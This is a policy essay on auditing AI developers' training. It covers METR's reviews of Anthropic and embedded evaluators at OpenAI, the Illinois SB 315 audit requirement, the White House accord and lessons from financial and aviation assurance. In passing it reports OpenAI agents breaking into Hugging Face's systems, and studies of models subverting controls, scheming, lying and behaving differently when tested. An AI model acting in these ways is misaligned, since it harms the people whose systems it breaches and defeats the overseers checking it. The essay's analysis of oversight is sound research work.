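The European summaries and the Stanford index rely on what developers write about themselves. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further by letting staff of outside organisations work in their offices and see internal data. Whether this amounts to an audit of training depends on which records the visitors can open, which questions they may pursue and what they may publish.

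### A scale for judging audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an examination of risks across the company. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

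In January 2026, the group described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. It proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

For example, a company might claim that no grader read a model's chain of thought. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read the company's account of its own checks and ask questions about it. Further up, the auditor would sample episodes from the logs and check what each grader received. At the top, the auditor would also have to verify that the logs were genuine and included every training run.

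Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of confirming what the company preselected. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, first reviewed Anthropic's claims from outside the company. In May 2026 it published its opinion of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

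The argument drew on an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

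METR's June review of Claude Mythos 5, conducted before the model's release, was more limited. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the ordinary programming interface. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, so the tests could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on past trends and on what it called a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic.

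Both reviews were useful, since an outsider who re-tallies survey responses can catch an error the company missed. But neither was meant to establish what data Anthropic used or what its graders rewarded.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices.

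METR published a major assessment of Anthropic three weeks later, but did most of the work before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is therefore limited evidence of what the employee-like arrangement can achieve.

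METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the information Anthropic provided included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

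METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, this number had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this substantially uncertain.

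Even this question about speed depends partly on training records. Worse contamination since October 2025 could also have made the scores rise faster. Metrics on the amount of training cannot rule this out, so someone has to search the training data.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators report that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

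The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz reports that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers learn that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but they cannot examine its reasoning.

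The redactions matter because METR's estimate is close to a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it does not settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. In a securities filing that week, the company said it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

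More evidence could help to decide between them, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have read the same material differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can test this.

METR's access did reveal more about one of Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report and given METR a longer private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.

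METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close to two the company thought the acceleration was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

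A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

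METR could reduce this problem slightly by publishing a hash of the full report alongside the redacted one. A court or regulator that later obtained the full report could then use the hash to check that it had not been altered.

### Six days at OpenAI, then four pilots

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let in outside investigators. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises the terms of the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

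Under such terms, investigators can check parts of the company's account but can do little to follow unexpected leads. Without access to the model, they also cannot test whether it would behave the same way again. Their report covered a single incident, so it could not provide assurance about OpenAI's training in general.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

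Apollo Research has the most direct assignment on training. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people will work at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive for such subversion and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about detectability is harder to defend if graders have accidentally scored the reasoning, as they did in some of OpenAI's earlier models.

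*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI promises Apollo Research "selected" models and checkpoints, "relevant" training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. The adjectives matter because they may let OpenAI choose what Apollo sees. If Apollo drew 3,000 training episodes at random from a complete index and found none that rewarded subversion, it could be 95% confident that at most about one episode in 1,000 did so. The same result would not support that conclusion if OpenAI had selected the episodes. Even with a random sample, a run of ten million episodes could still contain about 10,000 that rewarded subversion.

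METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will have samples of the checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. METR can set its own priorities within that one run. Whether it could find an error like exposed reasoning depends on whether the transcripts also record what each grader received. OpenAI's quoted terms do not specify this.

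Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares this role to contract work.

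The table compares the reviews by what they could establish about training. The last three had published no results by early December.

| Review | Time and staff | Material | Does it examine training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February risk report | Published May 2026 | The report, its survey results and some non-public material | No, it assesses an argument about risk |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5 | Published June 2026 | 38 software tasks and a little company information | No, it measures capability |
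| METR on Anthropic's research speed | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Training metrics, internal scores and about 15 interviews | Only to estimate the speed of progress |
| Hugging Face breach at OpenAI | Six days, three researchers | Seven agreed questions, without queries to the main model | Not as its subject |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and intervention records | Yes, for incentives to subvert controls |
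| METR at OpenAI | Planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Yes, for misaligned behaviour in one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected company tests, models and past transcripts | Partly, through transcripts |

METR's work on research speed goes beyond AAL-1 in some respects, since METR used a great deal of non-public information and considered more than one product, but it addressed only one question. No review completed by early December tested a developer's public statement about its training data or rewards against the underlying records. Apollo's report on training incentives could be the first to come close to doing so.

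### What auditors can do with more access, data or computing power

Developers and evaluators mostly argue about access. Goyal and colleagues compared the value of access with that of two other resources, data and computing power. In their experiments, data means the number of questions the auditor may ask a model, and computing power means the size of the auditor's own analysis program, a small neural network called a probe.

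Access ranged from the model's final answer, through the raw score or word probabilities behind it, to the activity of its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. The group added these layers one at a time, starting from the output. It trained a probe for every combination of the three resources and recorded how well the best design did. Combinations that performed equally well lie on one curve. If an auditor with little access and many questions does as well as one with more access and fewer questions, one resource can replace the other.

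The simplest task was to measure a fairness gap,

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |.

If a model gives one group an average approval probability of 0.70 and another 0.62, the gap is 0.08. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 questions and answers per estimate. Data and computing power improved the estimates more than access did. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages, so the random error in estimating it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions. Going from 4 questions to 100 would cut that error about fivefold.

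Access was decisive when the audited company might cheat. In this task, a dishonest developer answered some questions with the model's response to a different input. The probe had to spot these substitutions in 1,500 further classifiers, and the hidden layers closest to the input helped most. This is probably because many inputs could produce the same final answer, which is a single number, while the early layers still carry much of the original input.

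In the third task, the probe had to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the first hidden layer, the one nearest the output, was crucial, while data and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies the probe had not been trained on, a larger probe helped, but additional layers did not always help.

These results suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals could sometimes let an auditor ask the model more questions instead. They don't show that this works for every audit. The first two tasks used very small models, and the probes were trained on labelled examples that a real auditor may not have. Goyal and colleagues also point out that other methods might do better with the same resources.

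More importantly for an audit of training, the experiments cover only access to finished models. The group suggests that others could extend the framework to documents and logs, but more testing of a model may be a very poor substitute for those records. More runs of SHADE-Arena, for example, could have measured more precisely how well Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 keep secrets, but would not have revealed what the graders had received during training.

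### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo adds that the problems behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so a final test could not have caught them.

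Apollo Research would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but the accidental grading of reasoning supports it, because the errors were visible in training records and hard to detect in the finished models. An evaluator who works inside the company can also learn about records that an outsider may never know to ask for.

That requires the evaluator to talk to employees freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if OpenAI employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees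 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Another rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If, for example, an engineer mentions that a grader could read the reasoning for one week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents rumours from being published as findings, but it also means Apollo needs the logs, because without them OpenAI can keep the engineer's remark out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

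### Dependence, redaction and too few evaluators

The first objection is that evaluators may come to depend on the companies that admit them. AP (2026) called METR an independent monitoring group, which is largely fair in financial terms. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free access to the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

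An evaluator can replace lost funding more easily than lost access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Both arrangements give Transluce a reason to avoid antagonising OpenAI.

Previous collaboration can create similar difficulties. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent models from scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training rewards subversion. This experience makes the team more competent but may also make them slower to question methods they know well. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is a good sign of independence, but an auditor should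 not have a financial interest in a possible sale to its client.

Redaction is the more serious problem for readers, though the companies have a reasonable case for some of it. Anthropic explains that certain safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would interest competitors and might make other companies' models dangerous sooner. But an audit of training is almost entirely about such details. If companies consistently redact them, the public will usually get the auditor's conclusions without the evidence.

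Some of the new terms limit the damage. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. However, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo regards internal use as one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

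Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A second expert body with access to all of METR's evidence could check whether that evidence supports the conclusion, without making any of it public. Anthropic did not offer anything like this when it refused the British committee.

There are also few people to do the work. METR has six staff at Anthropic and has planned two assessments at OpenAI. It lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies it has worked with. If a few organisations assess every leading developer, a gap in one evaluator's methods will affect assessments at several companies. The evaluators will also have to choose which claims to check, and they are unlikely to put a buyer's question about medical data ahead of catastrophic risk.

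Goyal and colleagues contrast this small group with a much larger pool of outside auditors, who would be more independent but have less access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The two groups could divide the work, with embedded evaluators concentrating on training records, which nobody else can open, and publishing their procedures for others to criticise. For questions such as fairness, where more data can make up for less access, developers could let many outside auditors run large numbers of queries without revealing how the model was trained.

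## Laws and pledges that require outside auditors in the United States

METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators could work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In September 2026, six companies promised President Donald Trump that they would bring in outside auditors, and they have since agreed to hire them by 31 December. Both the law and the promise concern the control of dangerous models, and neither explicitly requires an auditor to check what a developer has said about its training data or rewards.

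### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

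The act applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a developer must hire an auditor if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the threshold. A small vendor that adapts another company's frontier model for hospitals would not need an audit because its revenue would be too low.

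The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and must not make materially false statements about following its framework.

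The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Wrong visit notes at a hospital would not count, no matter how many patients they harmed.

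The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract, such as Arthur Andersen's with Enron, would disqualify a firm. It also did not limit how many consecutive years a developer may use the same auditor.

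The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could weaken an audit of training. If an auditor samples 300 training episodes but cannot record which ones, the developer can dispute the finding and nobody can easily repeat the check.

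The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the methods used and the information reviewed, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

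Developers may redact information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This gives them less freedom than Anthropic had with METR's assessment, where it could redact any non-public information. But developers treat most details of their data and rewards as trade secrets, so a reader may still learn little about training.

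It is unclear whether state officials could see the full report. One provision gives them access on request "with redactions", while another exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The act does not require the developer to keep training logs, datasets or checkpoints, so an auditor examining last year's training run has to rely on whatever the company saved.

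Only the attorney general can enforce these rules in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues guessed that continuous access for an auditor would cost several million dollars a year, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation. The fine alone is a weak incentive, though bad publicity would probably deter a large developer from skipping the audit.

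### How training could come within the Illinois audit

Training data and rewards are not among the ten subjects that a framework must cover, so they become part of the audit only if the developer includes them. Suppose a framework relies on monitors that read the model's chain of thought, and the developer promises in it that no grader will score this reasoning during training. The developer has to follow its framework, so the auditor would have good grounds to ask for a log of what each grader received. If the developer promised only to "consider" whether the reasoning was reliable, the auditor could confirm compliance by reading the minutes of a meeting.

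The developer therefore writes much of the standard for its own audit. It can largely avoid the risk of a non-compliance finding and a fine by making vague promises about training instead of precise ones. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this problem by letting auditors choose their own criteria.

Auditors will also have to decide which deviations are material, because the act gives no threshold. Reasoning was accidentally exposed in 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. One auditor might object only to the 8% figure, while another might object to both or neither.

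The ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's statement that it did not train Claude Opus 4.5 on the chain of thought may have been an honest mistake of this kind. But a court could ask whether it is reasonable to publish such a statement without first checking the logs. Annual audits would make the exception harder to claim, particularly if an earlier auditor had recommended checking them.

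Employees could also reveal false or missing training records. The act prohibits retaliation against staff who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a violation, and it amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports. An engineer could tell the attorney general that the company had left a training run out of the index, whereas an auditor might never suspect that the run existed.

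### Disclosure in California and rules for auditors

California passed its own frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and of a similar New York law. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in either law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that under the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, developers mainly assess their own risks and disclose the results.

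The case for starting with disclosure is that legislators still know little about the risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. It also lets government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer works at Transluce, one of the evaluators now at OpenAI.

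Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026 that concern the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation, testified on the California bills and suggested wording for the Illinois bill.

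A register's value depends on what auditors must do to get on it. If the working groups require auditors to draw their own samples from a developer's logs, the state could exclude firms that only read the developer's summaries. If the groups require only general professional competence, people will learn little about the quality of an audit from the auditor's registration.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

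Illinois also needs such standards, because its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a written body of rules, but AI auditing has nothing comparable. The Transparency Coalition describes the framework that NIST released in 2023 as the only generally recognised one for managing AI risks. It is voluntary, NIST is revising it, and it is meant to help organisations manage risks, not to tell auditors how many training episodes to inspect.

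### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control in the two-page document:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into computer systems.
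2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

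The accord covers training more directly than the Illinois act does, because its controls must operate during training. An external auditor could test them by planting a faulty training environment, and the internal team could be responsible for checking what graders receive. But an auditor could find that the controls work well without comparing the company's published statements about its data with the data itself.

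The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, they will form the internal teams, hire the external auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

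The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. A company could ask its new auditor to help write them, but the auditor would then be judging its own work.

Nothing in the accord clearly forbids this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the gap is real. OpenAI might count one of the evaluators already working in its offices, another signatory might hire a firm to review its written policies, and both could say they had kept the promise.

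The signatories cannot count on the accord to satisfy Illinois law either. The state may let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own act, but only if the federal document requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A voluntary accord would probably not meet this condition, but a federal statute could. Such a statute would help developers facing what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls an emerging patchwork of state laws.

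### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of such a statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits.

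OpenAI endorsed that requirement in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, and that it supported only parts of the bill. The endorsement weakens the argument that audits are unworkable for a leading developer. It is not strong evidence of how demanding the audits would be, since a company that already gives evaluators access might welcome a rule that imposes similar costs on its competitors.

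Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that none of the main federal proposals had become law by 4 December. It also reports that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Auditors might therefore have to judge each company against its own promises, as in Illinois. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies.

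The table compares the state measures and the accord.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Criteria | Who may audit | Who receives the report | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, from 2028 | The act and the developer's own framework | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | State officials and the public, with redactions | Only as far as the framework does |
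| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | – | No audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Working groups will write them | Registered auditors only | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Under study | Licensed auditors, if a later law follows | – | Not yet decided |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | Whether the company's controls work | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, not further defined | The board committee | Yes, the controls that operate during training |

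### The comparison with financial auditing

Supporters of mandatory audits often compare them to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition argues that investors can trust large companies' accounts because an auditing firm stakes its reputation on them, and a single fraud can destroy the firm. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them, and its collapse did not repay investors.

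After Enron, Congress created a board to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies, and restricted the consulting work that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Illinois has adopted a requirement for annual audits of AI developers, but not for inspections of the auditors. California's register of auditors could partly fill this gap if the state removes those who do poor work.

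Payment is another weakness. Illinois prohibits a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The state already charges large developers a fee to cover the act's running costs. A later law could use a similar fee to pay auditors chosen by the state, who would not risk losing a client by being strict.

Critics also doubt that auditors have reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in broader expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, that a system's uses are hard to foresee, and that experts disagree about the main risks.

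This is a good argument against asking an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against auditing training records. The right records can show whether a grader received a model's reasoning, or whether a filter ran over a dataset with a particular hash. In this respect, checking claims about training resembles accountants' work more than measuring a model's danger does. American legislators have nevertheless written their audit rules mostly around catastrophic risk.

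A narrow audit can also create false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

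The Illinois audit could mislead buyers in a similar way. A developer might truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had found that it complied with state law. A hospital might then assume the auditor had checked the model's medical training data or the accuracy of its notes, although the act doesn't require either check. Desai also warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and wants reports to make clear what the assessors did and did not examine.

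There may not be enough qualified people to do even this work well. All six signatories are supposed to hire auditors in the same month, and the small group of evaluators with experience inside AI companies is already busy. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group alone can assess a whole AI system, so many audits will need mixed teams. One new service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter, but it checks finished products, not training.

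Stricter qualifications would keep out unsuitable firms, but they could make the shortage worse and favour established firms such as Schellman. That is a reason to settle the requirements before audits become compulsory. The Illinois deadlines fall about a year after the accord's first ones. If California's working groups finish in that time, auditors in Illinois could treat the California standards as the "best practices" they must follow under the act.

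## What a buyer can rely on when a model must be fit for a purpose

A hospital cannot learn from an Illinois audit whether a model leaves medicines out of its summaries. Suppose the hospital wants to buy a product that summarises the discharge letters its doctors write when patients go home. When a patient returns, the admitting doctor would read half a page instead of 20. A small vendor sells the product, but a large developer trained the general-purpose model that writes the summaries. If a summary omits that doctors stopped a blood thinner because of bleeding, the admitting doctor may prescribe it again.

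The hospital needs at least four claims to be true:

| Claim | What the hospital can test | Does it depend on training? |
|---|---|---|
| The summaries are accurate for its own patients | Most of it, on a sample of its own letters | Partly, since gaps in the training data can cause errors that a small sample misses |
| They stay accurate after updates | It can repeat the tests if it knows about the update | Partly, since the developer may have retrained or replaced the model |
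| The model has no hidden behaviour | Very little | Almost entirely |
| The developer obtained its data lawfully | Almost nothing | Entirely |

The vendor can't vouch for the last two claims, because it did not train the model either. It can pass on the developer's system card and public data summary, which the hospital could have downloaded itself. A high score on a public medical benchmark doesn't prove the first claim, since the developer may have trained the model on the questions.

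### Learning assurance in aviation

Makers of conventional aircraft software trace safety-critical code back to written requirements. They can't do this for a trained model, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. In a paper quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the learning process. For a model that summarises discharge letters, the main steps would look like this:

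1. Requirements: the maker writes down what the model must do and under what conditions. For instance, it must list every current medicine and dose, for typed letters from adult wards.
2. Data management: the maker shows that the letters used for training and testing are correct, complete and representative of those wards.
3. Training: the maker controls and records the learning process, including the settings and versions used.
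4. Verification: the maker tests the trained model on letters it has never seen. It then tests the version that will run in service, because converting a model for other hardware can change its answers.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, explains that the stated operating conditions partly replace the missing link between code and requirements. An inspector can't say which rule produced an output, but can check that the model was working within the limits its maker declared. In our example, a letter from the children's ward would fall outside them.

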